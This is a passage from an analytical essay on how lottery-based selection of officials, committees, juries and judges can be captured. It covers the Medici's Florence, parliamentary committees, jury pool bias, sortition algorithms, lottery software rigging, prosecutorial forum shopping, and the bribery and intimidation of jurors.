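The system still excluded most of the population. Manual workers couldn't be drawn for office because their names weren't in the bags. In 1378 they rose in the Ciompi revolt and briefly won a share of the offices, but they soon lost it. In 1439 the city's chancellor, Leonardo Bruni, described the constitution as keeping the great noble families out of the most important offices and manual workers out of politics altogether (Sintomer, 2010).

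### How the Medici kept the lottery and controlled it

Florence's government tampered with the bags before the Medici did. By about 1387 it was drawing some of the priors from a special small bag of men it considered loyal, according to Brown University Library's *Brief Historical Overview*. Belloc and colleagues still cite historians, including John Najemy, who wrote the standard history of the earlier system, for the view that the draws themselves were random until at least the late 1420s.

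After Cosimo's return in 1434, the new regime held a fresh vetting vote and made new bags. It also relied on officials called *accoppiatori*, who decided which approved names went into the bags. In some years these officials picked the government by hand (*a mano*), which amounted to appointment. Even in years with a real draw (Dowlen's "blind break"), the Medici did not always need to interfere with it, because they controlled the choices before it.

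Belloc and colleagues used the surviving records to test how far this went. Between 1393 and 1426, only three families with a known political allegiance were drawn unusually often, and two of them opposed the Medici. Between 1427 and 1456, every such family belonged to the Medici network. This was still true from 1457 to 1479, and all the families with a known allegiance that were drawn unusually rarely in that period were opponents. We can't tell from these figures exactly who interfered or how, but chance alone is a poor explanation for such a one-sided pattern.

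Florence still shared its offices widely, so the change might have been hard to see from a list of officeholders. Cosimo himself rarely held office. The number of families in office didn't fall, and 145 families that had held no top office between 1393 and 1426 took about a fifth of the places over the next thirty years. Historian Nicolai Rubinstein saw this opening as a deliberate strategy. Many newcomers were wealthy taxpayers who had wanted a voice in government and now owed it to the Medici. The regime also filled the bags with the names of boys too young to serve, which showed their fathers that the family had a future in politics.

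Control of the offices was profitable. Before the Medici took over, Florence paid lenders about the same interest whatever their faction, but afterwards it paid members of the Medici faction more. Before 1427, each extra term in office was associated with a position about one percentile higher in the city's wealth ranking, but this link disappeared when Belloc and colleagues isolated the part of office-holding that came from the random draw. By 1480, each extra term was associated with a rise of about 4.5 percentiles. The Medici may have favoured men who were already getting richer, so this doesn't prove that office made people rich, but controlling for earlier wealth didn't weaken the link.

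### Lotteries in early parliaments

Nineteenth-century parliaments, which are more recent and better documented than the Italian republics, also used lotteries. Cirone and Van Coppenolle argue in *Bridging the Gap* that parliaments adopted them for the reason Dowlen gives for the republics, to stop one party or family from building a permanent base of power. Their main case is the budget committee of the French Third Republic, which rivalled the cabinet in influence. Each year officials divided about 580 deputies at random into 11 groups, breaking up the factions before anyone voted, as in Venice. Each group then met briefly to elect three members of the committee.

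Landowners and factory owners made up between 10% and 30% of the chamber but, on average, less than 10% of the committee. Lawyers, doctors and other middle-class professionals were overrepresented on the committee, as were younger deputies and those from the political centre. This alone doesn't show that the lottery weakened the rich, because the deputies might have chosen the same people without it.

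In 1910 the chamber began giving each party seats in proportion to its size. An attempt to save the lottery failed by 300 votes to 196. The well-organised parties on the right and left mostly wanted the change, while the large but loosely organised centre was less keen. Afterwards, wealthy deputies became more likely to join the committee, and deputies who had recently switched parties became less likely to. That fits the idea that party leaders used the seats to reward loyalty. But the comparison covers only one parliamentary term on either side of the reform, and some of the wealthy deputies may have gained because conservative parties now got their proportional share of seats. The socialist leader Jean Jaurès had defended proportional seats as a guarantee for minorities. A fixed share protects a minority party more reliably than a draw, but it also makes each deputy more dependent on the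 party's leaders.

The Reichstag, the parliament of the German Empire founded in 1871, also divided its members into random groups that chose committees. Without waiting for a reform, party factions soon began to influence the groups' choices, and by 1893 they had replaced the lottery with proportional shares. Unlike the Medici, who had captured Florence's lottery before the draw, the German parties captured theirs after it, when the groups still had to vote.

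Cirone and Van Coppenolle found similar lotteries in Denmark, Austria and the Netherlands, and argue that they generally disappeared once parties were strong enough to take over. In *Committees, Lotteries and Institutional Reform*, Zubek and van der Togt offer another explanation for the Dutch reforms of 1868 to 1888. They emphasise the need for committees that could supply better information, since a randomly chosen committee may have no member who understands a subject such as railways.

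## Rigging the pool or the draw

The Medici did not need to rig the draw because they controlled which names went into the bags. A modern lottery has more stages, and people can interfere at each one. Officials compile a list, some people on it decline to serve, lawyers or organisers remove others, and a computer often picks the panel. Before all this, someone may be able to choose which town's judges and residents will handle the case.

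### Who gets onto the list

Until 1968, many US federal courts found jurors through the "key man" system. Court officials asked well-connected local people to recommend jurors, who tended to be people they knew. Congress then required federal courts to draw names at random, but some states kept versions of the old system. In Texas, a judge appointed a few commissioners, who picked the potential grand jurors themselves. The Supreme Court examined the results from one Texas county in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977). About 79% of the county's residents were Mexican American, so a random draw would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans among the 870 people summoned over 11 years, but the commissioners had picked 339. The Court calculated that the probability of so large a gap occurring by chance was less than one in 10¹⁴⁰.

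A random draw doesn't help people who are missing from the list. In the early 1990s, a defendant's challenge revealed that a federal jury list for the Hartford area of Connecticut contained nobody from Hartford itself. The city's name had run over into the next column of a computer file, and the program read the final "d" as "deceased". The list also left out New Britain, so it lacked the two cities where most of the area's Black and Hispanic residents lived. The omissions seem to have been accidental, but deliberate ones could have looked the same. Comparing the number of names from each town with the census would have exposed the problem.

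Even small changes to a pool can alter verdicts. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson, 2012) studied felony trials in two Florida counties, where the mix of people called for each trial varied by chance. Juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white ones when no Black people were called, but the gap disappeared when at least one was.

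### Who volunteers

Citizens' assemblies depend on volunteers, whereas courts can compel people to serve on juries. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households to fill 110 places, and only about 6% of the letters produced a volunteer. People with more education or a strong interest in the subject are usually more willing to accept.

A faction could exploit this without breaking any rule. Suppose organisers invite 30,000 people at random and 5% of them belong to a campaign group. If 5% of members and non-members alike accepted, the group would have 75 of the 1,500 volunteers. If it persuaded half of its invited members to accept, it would have 750 out of 2,175, or 34%. Quotas for age, sex and region wouldn't correct this if the group had members in every quota category. Compulsory service would correct it, which is one reason Bagg wanted it for his oversight juries.

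### Strikes

Once a court has drawn potential trial jurors, the lawyers can ask the judge to remove any number of them for cause, for instance because a juror knows the defendant. Each side also gets a limited number of peremptory challenges, which let it remove jurors without giving a reason. In most federal felony trials the prosecution gets six and the defence ten. The Supreme Court has banned peremptory challenges based on race since 1986, but a lawyer accused of making one can usually offer some other reason.

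In *The Jury Sunshine Project* (2018), Ronald Wright, Kami Chavis and Gregory Parks collected records on nearly 30,000 potential jurors in North Carolina felony trials. Prosecutors removed about 20% of the Black jurors available to them and 10% of the white ones. Defence lawyers removed about 22% of the white jurors and 10% of the Black ones.

The power to remove people from a jury is much more dangerous when only one side has it, because when both sides have it, each removes the other's supporters. The faction with 30% of the pool that needs nine votes out of 12 would get them in only 0.2% of honest draws. If the court draws 18 people and the faction can remove six opponents, its chance rises to about 6%. If the court draws 24 and the other side can also remove six, the chance falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume that both sides can tell who supports whom, which real lawyers can only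 guess. Grand juries have no peremptory challenges, but a prosecutor who gets a sceptical grand juror excused gains a similar advantage, with no defence lawyer in the room to object.

### Quotas and the reward for lying

Organisers of citizens' assemblies use quotas to correct for a skewed pool, but this gives volunteers unequal chances. If 700 of 1,000 volunteers have degrees and the panel needs 30 people with degrees and 70 without, a graduate has a 4% chance of selection and a non-graduate has a 23% chance. A graduate who hides her degree becomes more than five times as likely to be chosen.

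Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain how the choice of algorithm affects that temptation. Many different lotteries can satisfy the same set of overlapping quotas, so the algorithm needs a rule for dividing the chances of selection among volunteers. To give everyone a fair opportunity, a widely used rule called Leximin first makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. But Leximin does not limit the highest chances, so someone who claims a rare combination of traits can sometimes guarantee themselves a seat.

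In an invented example, an assembly on climate policy needs ten people. Five must be graduates and five non-graduates, and five must be worried about climate change and five not. The pool has 101 worried graduates, 20 unworried graduates and 20 worried non-graduates. If everyone answers honestly, every valid panel has five unworried graduates and five worried non-graduates. No worried graduate can serve, because the quotas would then require an unworried non-graduate, and the pool has none.

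Then one of the worried graduates pretends to be an unworried non-graduate. Each panel that includes the liar has room for exactly one of the 100 remaining worried graduates. Leximin raises those people's chances from zero as far as possible, which requires putting the liar on every panel.

The opposite rule, Minimax, makes the highest chance of any volunteer as low as possible. It greatly reduces the reward for lying, but it can leave many honest people with little or no chance. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its main version minimises

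(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

The first part grows when somebody's chance is too high and the second when somebody's is too low. In the example, the average chance is about 7%, and the three rules give these results:

| Rule | The liar | Each remaining worried graduate | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 1% | 20% |
| Minimax | 24% | 0.24% | 24% |
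| Goldilocks | 71% | 0.71% | 21% |

Under Goldilocks, this liar still gets a much better chance of selection, because nobody else in the pool claims the same rare combination. The algorithm's mathematical guarantee is most useful when every combination present in the pool has many volunteers. A group of c liars then can't raise any member's chance by more than about √c/n, where n is the size of the pool, ignoring a constant factor. Quadrupling the number of liars only doubles this limit. Quadrupling the size of the pool cuts it to a quarter, so sending out more invitations is a fairly cheap defence.

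The guarantee is also deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that liars know the algorithm and everyone else's traits, can lie about anything without consequence, and may try to lower a rival's chance or take seats from another group as well as get in themselves. On data from real citizens' assemblies, Baharav and Flanigan found that Goldilocks nearly matched Leximin's lowest chances and Minimax's highest ones at the same time in most cases, although no algorithm was guaranteed to do so. It also combined the two aims far better than the older method they tested. The trade-off therefore seems milder in practice than in the worst case, although organisers still can't check whether somebody is really unworried about climate change.

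### Equal chances can still hide a bloc

A lottery can favour a faction even when every volunteer has the same chance of selection. Suppose a faction has 60 of the 1,000 volunteers for a 100-seat assembly, and the organisers prepare 1,000 possible panels and choose one at random. If we ignore quotas and the organisers compile the list honestly, the faction would have about six seats on a typical panel. But they could instead put all 60 members on the same 100 panels and no others. Every volunteer would still have a 10% chance of selection, but the faction would also have a 10% chance of winning a majority.

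de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point to the gap that makes this possible. Many different lotteries give volunteers identical individual chances, and the algorithms behind Leximin and Goldilocks leave the choice among them to technical details of the software. They also tend to use relatively few panels, so some people's selections can be strongly linked even when nobody intends it.

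Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same chance, which makes the result as unpredictable as the quotas allow (maximum entropy). The software does this by working through the volunteers step by step to count the valid panels. Drawing names at random and starting again whenever a panel missed the quotas would give the same result, but it would take far too long for a real assembly. The software worked for 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed only where there were unusually many quotas.

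This method leaves organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. Its panels also had a wider mix of combined traits than those from existing algorithms. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one category of quotas, such as age, the method's panels were more likely than the existing algorithms' panels to meet those quotas anyway. Individual chances are less equal than under Leximin or Goldilocks, but more equal than under an older method from the Sortition Foundation. A second version lets organisers set the individual chances first and then makes everything else as random as possible, which would prevent the trick with the 60 loyalists.

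de Azevedo and Gölz also proved that, as pools grow, the basic version resists lying about as well as any method can. In the ten-person example, however, it would still give the liar a 91% chance. It is probably better at stopping organisers from stacking a panel than at stopping a well-informed volunteer from getting onto a small one.

### Rigging the machine

A fair algorithm doesn't protect a draw if someone has altered the program that runs it. Eddie Tipton was in charge of information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, and he also wrote the software that picked winning numbers for American state lotteries. He added code that used a predictable starting number, or seed, only on three dates a year, and only if the draw fell on certain weekdays and late enough in the evening. Tipton could then narrow the winning numbers to a few hundred combinations and buy them all, or have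 friends buy them.

Tipton and his associates won prizes in five states between 2005 and 2011. The scheme began to be exposed after an anonymous group tried to claim a $16.5 million Hot Lotto ticket in Iowa through a company in Belize. Investigators released shop video of the buyer, and people who knew Tipton recognised him. They later found his code on an old machine from Wisconsin, and he pleaded guilty in 2017. Testing the machine's output on an ordinary day would not have revealed the rigging. A program that assigns judges could hide a similar trick, for example by choosing at random unless a particular defendant's name appeared.

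Suspicion can grow without proof of fraud, as it did in Poland. In 2018 the country began assigning court cases to judges by lottery, using a national computer system run by the Ministry of Justice. The minister was also the chief prosecutor, so his ministry ran the lottery that picked judges for his prosecutors' cases. The ministry refused to disclose how the system worked. Campaigners went to court, and in 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information. The ruling was progress, but a published description can't prove that the program on the ministry's computers follows it.

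Organisers can avoid much of this problem by making the last step physical. For some citizens' assemblies, they publish an anonymised list of 1,000 possible panels and then pick one live, for example with numbered balls. Volunteers can work out their chances by counting how many panels they appear on, and anyone can look for groups of people who always appear together. Baharav and Flanigan found that converting their algorithm's results into such a list reduced fairness and resistance to lying only slightly, if at all.

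Another method is to publish the program and the seed, so that anyone can repeat the draw. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, picks the voting members of its nominating committee this way. It publishes the numbered list of volunteers first and then takes the seed from figures it can't control, such as the results of public lotteries. If the organisers knew the seed before publishing the list, they could keep adding or removing volunteers until the program produced a panel they liked.

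These checks protect only the draw. An auditor could confirm every number in Connecticut's lottery without noticing that Hartford was missing from the pool. Publishing a list of names would also help bribers, so courts may prefer to publish only an anonymised version and let independent auditors inspect the full records.

### Choosing the judge by choosing the town

A prosecutor who can choose where to bring a case may not need to tamper with any list or machine. American federal courts are divided into districts, and many districts into smaller divisions with their own courthouses. Fort Pierce, Florida, has a single resident district judge, Aileen Cannon. President Trump appointed her, and in 2024 she dismissed the criminal case against him over classified documents. Fort Pierce also has "a majority conservative jury pool", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Miami Office Readies Conspiracy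 Probe Into Trump Enemies* (2025). Before the documents case ended, WPTV, a local television station, described a pool of 18,000 registered voters from five counties that leaned heavily Republican.

In September 2025 the district's chief judge, Cecilia Altonaga, granted a government request for an extra grand jury in Fort Pierce, starting in January 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Administrative Order 2025-74* (2025)). Trump's allies had called for a grand jury there to investigate former officials who had investigated him. One of the targets was John Brennan, who ran the CIA when it helped assess Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Prosecutors were examining whether he had lied to Congress and, more broadly, whether officials had conspired against Trump.

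Brennan's alleged lie took place in Washington. Perez and Rabinowitz report in *Inside the Justice Department's shakeup of the John Brennan investigation* that career prosecutors had concluded Washington was the only workable place to charge it. The lead prosecutor also thought the evidence was too weak, and the department removed her from the case. Her replacement, Joseph diGenova, who had publicly accused Brennan of conspiring against Trump, set up his team at the Fort Pierce courthouse. The Miami Herald's *Justice Dept. 'weaponized' South Florida office to target ex-CIA chief* reported that he was using a Miami grand jury to gather evidence but hoped to get the indictment from the Fort Pierce grand jury.

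In December 2025 Brennan's lawyers asked Altonaga to make sure that a neutral process chose the judge. Their letter, reproduced in Southern District of Florida Blog's *John Brennan asks Chief Judge Altonaga to prevent forum shopping* (2025), alleged that the department had already tried districts in Pennsylvania and Virginia. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, called the investigation legitimate and replied that "these bad actors are clearly concerned about their liability" (Law&Crime's *'Bad actors are clearly concerned'*). That accusation does not explain the choice of Fort Pierce. The department declined to discuss the investigation with Perez and Rabinowitz, but said of the prosecutor's removal that moving lawyers between cases was routine.

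There is a plausible legal argument for Florida. Prosecutors can generally bring a conspiracy case wherever someone took a step to advance the conspiracy, and diGenova's team was also looking at the FBI's 2022 search of Trump's home in Palm Beach, which is in the same district. This argument would explain the choice of district better than the choice of courthouse, since the district has another courthouse in nearby West Palm Beach. By September 2026 the department was sending witnesses new subpoenas, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *New grand jury subpoenas being sent in investigation targeting Trump-Russia probe* (2026). Brennan received one, according to ABC News' *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation* (2026).

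The grand jurors and the judge who supervises them are separate targets for capture. The pool affects who votes on an indictment. Talking Points Memo's *Aileen Cannon Is Back In A Bad Sequel To Her Trump Debut* explains that the supervising judge decides whether witnesses can refuse to answer the grand jury's questions, and whether to jail those who defy an order to testify. Random assignment does nothing where only one judge is available, and rotation may not help much either. One duty roster from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) alternated Cannon with another judge each month in 2026, so if duty judges handled disputes over testimony, prosecutors could wait for the month they wanted. Another roster from the same court listed her for the whole year.

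### The hospital subpoenas in Texas

Courts have said much more about the Justice Department's use of the Northern District of Texas. In 2025 the department sent more than 20 hospitals and clinics demands for records about gender-affirming care for minors. After several courts blocked these demands, the department asked the Texas court on 30 April 2026 to enforce one against Rhode Island Hospital, which doesn't operate in Texas. According to Law Dork, a legal news site, filing there gave the department a good chance of getting Judge Reed O'Connor. The case went to him, and within hours he ordered the hospital to comply, before hearing its side.

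The department said it was conducting its investigation in that district, but didn't explain further why a Rhode Island hospital's records belonged there (Dawson (2026), in *Texas Emerges as Focus of New Trump Administration Actions*). Mary McElroy, a federal judge in Rhode Island, said at a hearing, "It's pretty clear to me that this was shopped to Texas" (Minnesota Lawyer, *Rhode Island judge slams DOJ over probe of gender-affirming care*, 2026). The next day she cancelled the demand and found that prosecutors had "misrepresented and withheld information" (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Blasts DOJ, Blocks Transgender Care Records Release*, 2026). She also noted that the Texas judge had once called the department a "frequent forum shopper" (News From The States).

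O'Connor still told the hospital to give the records to his court while the appeals continued, and accused it of "flagrant attempts to avoid compliance with lawful orders" (Bloomberg Law's *Texas Judge Still Demands Trans Care Data Despite Clashing Order* (2026)). So a faction that has picked its court can get a useful order even when a judge elsewhere considers the effort improper.

The department also turned to grand juries. On 6 May it withdrew its demand to a children's hospital at Stanford, in California, and the next day it served a nearly identical one from a Texas grand jury. Judge Patrick Pitts, quoted in Just Security, concluded that the department wanted "to avoid another loss" and to force any challenge into a friendlier court. He found that records of care in California had no apparent relevance to any crime prosecutors could charge in northern Texas. In New York, Judge Katherine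 Failla said a similar demand came from "a hand-picked faraway jurisdiction". Both judges blocked the department from getting the patients' identities, and it appealed.

Courts could make this harder by drawing a judge from the whole district. In a district with 20 judges, a prosecutor seeking a particular judge would succeed 5% of the time, provided the court didn't allow repeated attempts. In 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for federal courts, recommended district-wide draws for civil cases that seek to block state or national policies. O'Connor's district declined to adopt the recommendations, according to Balls & Strikes, a site critical of conservative judges. The recommendations wouldn't have covered grand jury investigations. Prosecutors could also still choose among the country's 94 districts, so courts also have to enforce the rule that a case needs a real connection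 to the district where it's brought.

### Telling a rigged draw from luck

A rigged draw may leave no visible sign of favouritism, whereas if a governor appoints her business partner to a court, everybody can see whom she chose and ask why. Suppose a court has ten judges and a faction's favourite gets an important case. An honest lottery would give him that case one time in ten, so the result is almost no proof of rigging. If he gets at least four of five important cases, which would happen by chance about once in 2,200 times, somebody should inspect the software. But a faction that needs only one case can stop before a pattern appears. Even a suspicious pattern can mislead if critics decide which cases are "important" after seeing who got them.

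Tampering with the pool is often easier to find because a list contains many names. The bias in *Castaneda* was clear from 870 summonses, and the Connecticut error was obvious once someone checked for Hartford residents. A volunteer's lie about an opinion is much harder to catch. Peremptory challenges usually leave a court record, but researchers may need to combine records from hundreds of trials to distinguish prejudice from a lawyer's ordinary judgement about one juror.

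The choice of a courthouse is about as visible as a biased appointment. Reporters identified the advantages of Fort Pierce before its new grand jury had met, and judges criticised the Texas filings within weeks. Opponents therefore have a chance to respond, but there is no guarantee that anyone with authority will intervene. Rigging an unverified lottery is harder to detect. It may be a crime, as it was in Tipton's case, but his scheme lasted for years because the winning tickets looked like luck.

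## Bribing, threatening and exposing jurors

An honest draw stops a faction from choosing the jurors, but once it knows their names it can still try to bribe or threaten them. Bagg answers that the authorities can police bribes and threats more easily than career pressure, and the difference in evidence supports this. A bribe leaves cash, phone records and sometimes a witness, whereas a regulator who goes easy on an industry may have committed no crime. But the police have to hear about a bribe before they can investigate it, and catching whoever made a threat doesn't help much if the juror has already given in.

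A jury's resistance to threats also depends on its decision rule. Suppose verdicts must be unanimous and a faction threatens all 12 jurors to block a conviction. If each juror has a 10% chance of giving in (an invented figure), independently of the others, the faction's chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%, because it needs only one juror. Against a single judge as likely to give in as each juror, its chance would be 10%. The same threats would be nearly useless for forcing a conviction, because every juror who wanted to acquit would have to give in.

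England reduced this weakness in 1967, when Parliament allowed convictions by ten votes to two, partly because of concern about criminals bribing and threatening jurors. The faction then needs three jurors, and its chance falls to about 11%. But a court can then convict someone whom two jurors would acquit.

Threatening all 12 jurors also gives each of them a reason to call the police. If each has an even chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is one in 4,096. A careful faction that wants to block a unanimous verdict will therefore approach one juror and hope that juror complies without reporting it.

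### The Red Brigades trial in Turin

In May 1976 a court in Turin began trying 46 alleged members of the Red Brigades, an armed left-wing group. The court needed six lay assessors, citizens who sit and vote beside professional judges. Hof's *Der Prozess gegen den „historischen Kern" der Brigate Rosse in Turin* describes how the defendants threatened to kill any lawyer who agreed to defend them. In June the group shot dead Francesco Coco, the chief prosecutor in Genoa. The court couldn't find enough lawyers or assessors, and postponed the trial for almost a year. Five days before the new date, the Red Brigades killed Fulvio Croce, the head of Turin's bar association, who had been looking for a way to continue the trial. Many citizens reported sick, only four agreed to serve as assessors, and the judge adjourned the trial indefinitely.

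The Red Brigades frightened much of the pool of assessors at once by murdering two well-known people, without having to learn a single assessor's name. A lottery offers little protection against this kind of threat, because everyone who might be chosen has the same reason to be afraid. Better detection would not have helped either, since everybody already knew who was making the threats.

The government responded by letting courts call more lay assessors and replace those who failed to appear. It also raised assessors' pay. Trade unions and the Communist Party campaigned for people to serve, and more than 150,000 signed a petition in support of the trial. On 9 March 1978, 14 citizens appeared. The magazine *L'Espresso* wrote about them without printing their names. A week later the Red Brigades kidnapped the former prime minister Aldo Moro, whom they later killed. The trial went on, and in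 June the court convicted 29 defendants and acquitted 16.

Hof credits both the campaign and the new laws. Public anger at the group's murders also helped, so other countries may not be able to copy the result by raising jurors' pay alone. Members of right-wing parties had proposed abolishing the lay assessors or reducing their number, but opponents answered that the constitution guaranteed citizens a role in the courts. Relying on professional judges wouldn't have removed the danger. Time's *Another government falls* reported that terrorists killed two Italian judges and a prosecutor in one week in 1980.

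### Trials without juries

Diplock (1972), in *Report of the Commission to Consider Legal Procedures*, recommended that a judge sitting alone should try terrorist offences in Northern Ireland, because paramilitary groups might intimidate jurors and partisan jurors might acquit their own side. Diplock conceded that the jury system might not yet have broken down. Parliament created the "Diplock courts" the following year, and by the mid-1980s they were holding more than 300 trials a year. The judge had to give written reasons for a conviction, which juries do not give, and anyone convicted had an automatic right to appeal.

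It is hard to tell how much intimidation the change prevented. Jackson (1999) describes how Irish juries were reluctant to convict long before it, out of fear but also because of hostility to the state, sympathy for the accused and close ties with them. Conviction rates don't distinguish between these causes, and only intimidation is capture. A juror who acquits because she distrusts the police may be wrong, but no faction controls her vote.

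Judges became targets as well. The Irish Republican Army killed several, including Lord Justice Maurice Gibson, who died with his wife in a 1987 bombing. The state could guard a few dozen judges more easily than a new set of jurors for every trial, though Gibson's death shows that this protection could fail.

Trial without a jury has not been automatic for these offences since 2007. Northern Ireland's chief prosecutor, the Director of Public Prosecutions, decides case by case whether a paramilitary connection or something similar puts a jury trial at risk. The government extended this power until 31 July 2027, according to Hansard's *Justice and Security (Northern Ireland) Act 2007* (2025). The power lets one side of a criminal case choose between a jury drawn by lot and an appointed judge, though an honest prosecutor may use it well.

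Juries may also impose some discipline on the courts. In his *Response to Non-Jury Trials Consultation* (2024), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation complained of delays that he believed nobody would tolerate if a jury were waiting. He refused to support another extension of the non-jury trial provisions unless the government addressed those delays.

England's Criminal Justice Act 2003 set a stricter test for trials without a jury and left the decision to a judge. The prosecution must show a "real and present danger" of jury tampering, and that tampering would be so likely, even with police protection, that justice requires doing without a jury.

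Prosecutors first used the power successfully against four men accused of a £1.75 million armed robbery at Heathrow airport in 2004. An earlier trial had collapsed in 2008 after what the judge called a serious attempt at jury tampering. The police estimated that protecting a new jury could take 82 officers and cost about £6 million. In 2009 the Court of Appeal ordered a trial by judge alone, and the judge convicted all four the next year.

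A rule like this reduces the reward for tampering, because a defendant who interferes with one jury may not get another. But the Heathrow defendants never saw the evidence of tampering, which the courts kept secret to protect police sources and methods. A government that wanted to avoid a jury could abuse that secrecy, so protection against such abuse depends on a judge willing to reject weak evidence.

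### A bag of cash in Minnesota

Seven people went on trial in Minnesota in April 2024 in the Feeding Our Future case, which concerned an alleged $250 million fraud against a programme that paid for children's meals. In six weeks, a group of defendants found a juror, watched her and raised the money for a bribe. According to the IRS's *Fifth juror bribery defendant pleads guilty* (2025), two of them searched the internet for the juror's address and family, and looked at her Facebook account. They offered Ladan Ali, of Seattle, $150,000 to deliver the bribe, and gave her a photograph of the juror's car and a map of the garage where the juror parked.

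Ali tried to follow the juror home. She then falsely told the others that she had met the juror in a bar and that the juror wanted $500,000. They collected $200,000 in cash by the following afternoon. Ali secretly kept $80,000, Sahan Journal reported, and left the remaining $120,000 at the juror's home while an accomplice filmed the delivery. The juror reported it immediately.

The court dismissed her and sequestered the other jurors (kept them away from outside contact). Said Farah, one of the men behind the bribe, was then acquitted of fraud by jurors he hadn't paid. He later pleaded guilty to the bribery. His brother Abdiaziz was sentenced to ten years for the bribery in July 2026, according to the IRS's *Man sentenced to 120 months’ imprisonment for role in bribing a juror* (2026).

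This failure fits Abbink's bribery experiments, in which strangers were unreliable partners. The defendants couldn't check what their courier told them, and the video showed only that she had delivered some money. Even a willing juror couldn't have secured an acquittal without persuading all the other jurors.

But the authorities learned of the bribe only because the juror refused it. In 1987 the New York crime boss John Gotti won an acquittal after a juror, George Pape, offered his vote through a friend with criminal connections and received $60,000. The court had kept the jurors anonymous, but this didn't prevent the bribe because Pape made the offer himself. Prosecutors found out years later, when Gotti's deputy Salvatore Gravano began cooperating with them. Nobody knows how many other bribes went undiscovered, so we can't tell from these cases how often the police catch them. The cases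 support a narrower version of Bagg's claim, that bribery is easier to prosecute than career pressure once somebody talks.

### Exposure by strangers

People who have never met each other can also put pressure on a juror. In August 2023 a grand jury in Fulton County, Georgia, indicted Donald Trump and 18 others over attempts to overturn the state's 2020 election result. Georgia prints grand jurors' names on indictments, and within days people were posting online what they said were the jurors' addresses and other personal details. The district attorney, Fani Willis, told the court that police had taken steps to protect the jurors' homes, and the judge barred anyone from publishing details that could identify the future trial jurors. Voting in secret did little to protect the grand jurors, because strangers could assume that everyone on the list had voted to indict.

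The trial of Lindsay Clancy in Massachusetts shows that jurors can be exposed even when the official list stays secret. Clancy did not dispute killing her three children, and the jury had to decide whether she was criminally responsible. The judge declared a mistrial on 4 September 2026. Four days later the foreperson said on television that a lone juror had blocked an acquittal (Associated Press, *Holdout in Lindsay Clancy trial said he had reasonable doubt*, 2026). Other jurors described his reasoning in interviews, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted on 9 September that nobody appeared to have identified him publicly.

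By 20 September the holdout juror in the Lindsay Clancy case had publicly defended his guilty vote. *Lindsay Clancy Holdout Juror Defends Guilty Vote* (Giacomazzo, 2026) reported his lawyer's statement that he had received death threats, strangers had posted his personal details, and he had moved to a secure location. Two days later Judge William Sullivan indefinitely extended an existing order that kept the jury list and questionnaires from the public, citing a "real and present risk" of harm to the jurors (ABC News, *Judge in Lindsay Clancy case indefinitely impounds jury questionnaires*, 2026). The order couldn't protect the holdout from the attention he was already receiving, and it left jurors free to talk to reporters.

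Threats made after a mistrial can still affect a retrial. Prosecutors had not decided by 20 September whether to try Clancy again. If they did, any new juror who wanted to convict her would know what had happened to a juror who wanted to convict her at the first trial.

Supporters of the holdout raised more than $340,000 to cover his security and lost work. There is no reason to think he expected this when he voted, and he had real expenses. But future jurors might expect similar payments, and a faction could encourage that expectation by giving generously to such funds. This would be much harder to prosecute than a bag of cash, because the faction and the juror would not have to agree on anything before the vote.

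Protecting jurors can also make misconduct harder to investigate. Clancy's lawyers asked the judge to question the holdout and release a note about a juror. Prosecutors answered that releasing the note could make future juries reluctant to report problems, according to Law360's *Clancy Atty Seeks Jury Note, Sidebar Discussions About Juror*. Both concerns are reasonable, because a court that never questions jurors will miss some who lied or took money, but questioning every holdout gives the losing side another way to pressure them.

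Most jurors are never bribed, threatened or exposed. A trial lawyer writing in the New York State Bar Association's *Balancing Juror Security With the Right to a Fair Trial* had not heard of a single physical threat to a juror in their own criminal cases in 30 years of practice, though some jurors had been abused on social media. Most of the danger is in famous cases and cases against violent groups, where capture would also matter most.

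### Anonymous juries

American courts began using fully anonymous juries in the late 1970s, initially in trials of violent drug traffickers and organised crime figures. Federal law lets a judge keep jurors' names confidential when "the interests of justice so require". Many appeals courts allow an anonymous jury only if there is strong reason to believe the jury needs protection and the trial judge takes reasonable steps to protect the defendant's rights.

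Markowitz Herbold's *When the Jury is Your Client* explains how the federal appeals court for the western states assesses whether a jury needs to be anonymous. The court considers whether the defendant has links to organised crime, belongs to a group able to harm jurors or has interfered with the courts before. A long possible sentence or heavy publicity also counts in favour of anonymity. These factors are only a guide, and a judge can consider others. The appeals court for part of New England is strict about secrecy, and has held that the mere preferences of the judge or jurors aren't enough to justify it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Juror identities, questionnaires and other records*.

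Anonymity comes in several degrees, and they protect against different people.

| What the court does | Who can still learn the names |
|---|---|
| Withholds names from the public until the verdict | The defendant and lawyers during the trial, everyone afterwards |
| Withholds names from the public indefinitely | The defendant and lawyers |
| Gives names only to the lawyers | Anyone to whom a lawyer leaks them |
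| Calls jurors by number and gives names to neither side | Court staff, and anyone who recognises a juror |

Sealing the list of jurors from the public, as in the Clancy case, helps protect them from strangers but not from a corrupt defendant who already has the list. Even the strictest secrecy doesn't stop a juror like Pape from offering to sell a vote.

Defence lawyers object that identifying jurors by number instead of name suggests the defendant is dangerous. Judges often give a neutral explanation, such as keeping reporters away, but jurors may not believe it. Without names, lawyers also find it harder to check whether a juror has lied about knowing someone in the case, and outsiders find it harder to check the jury pool. An error like the omission of Hartford's residents could last longer if nobody could see the list.

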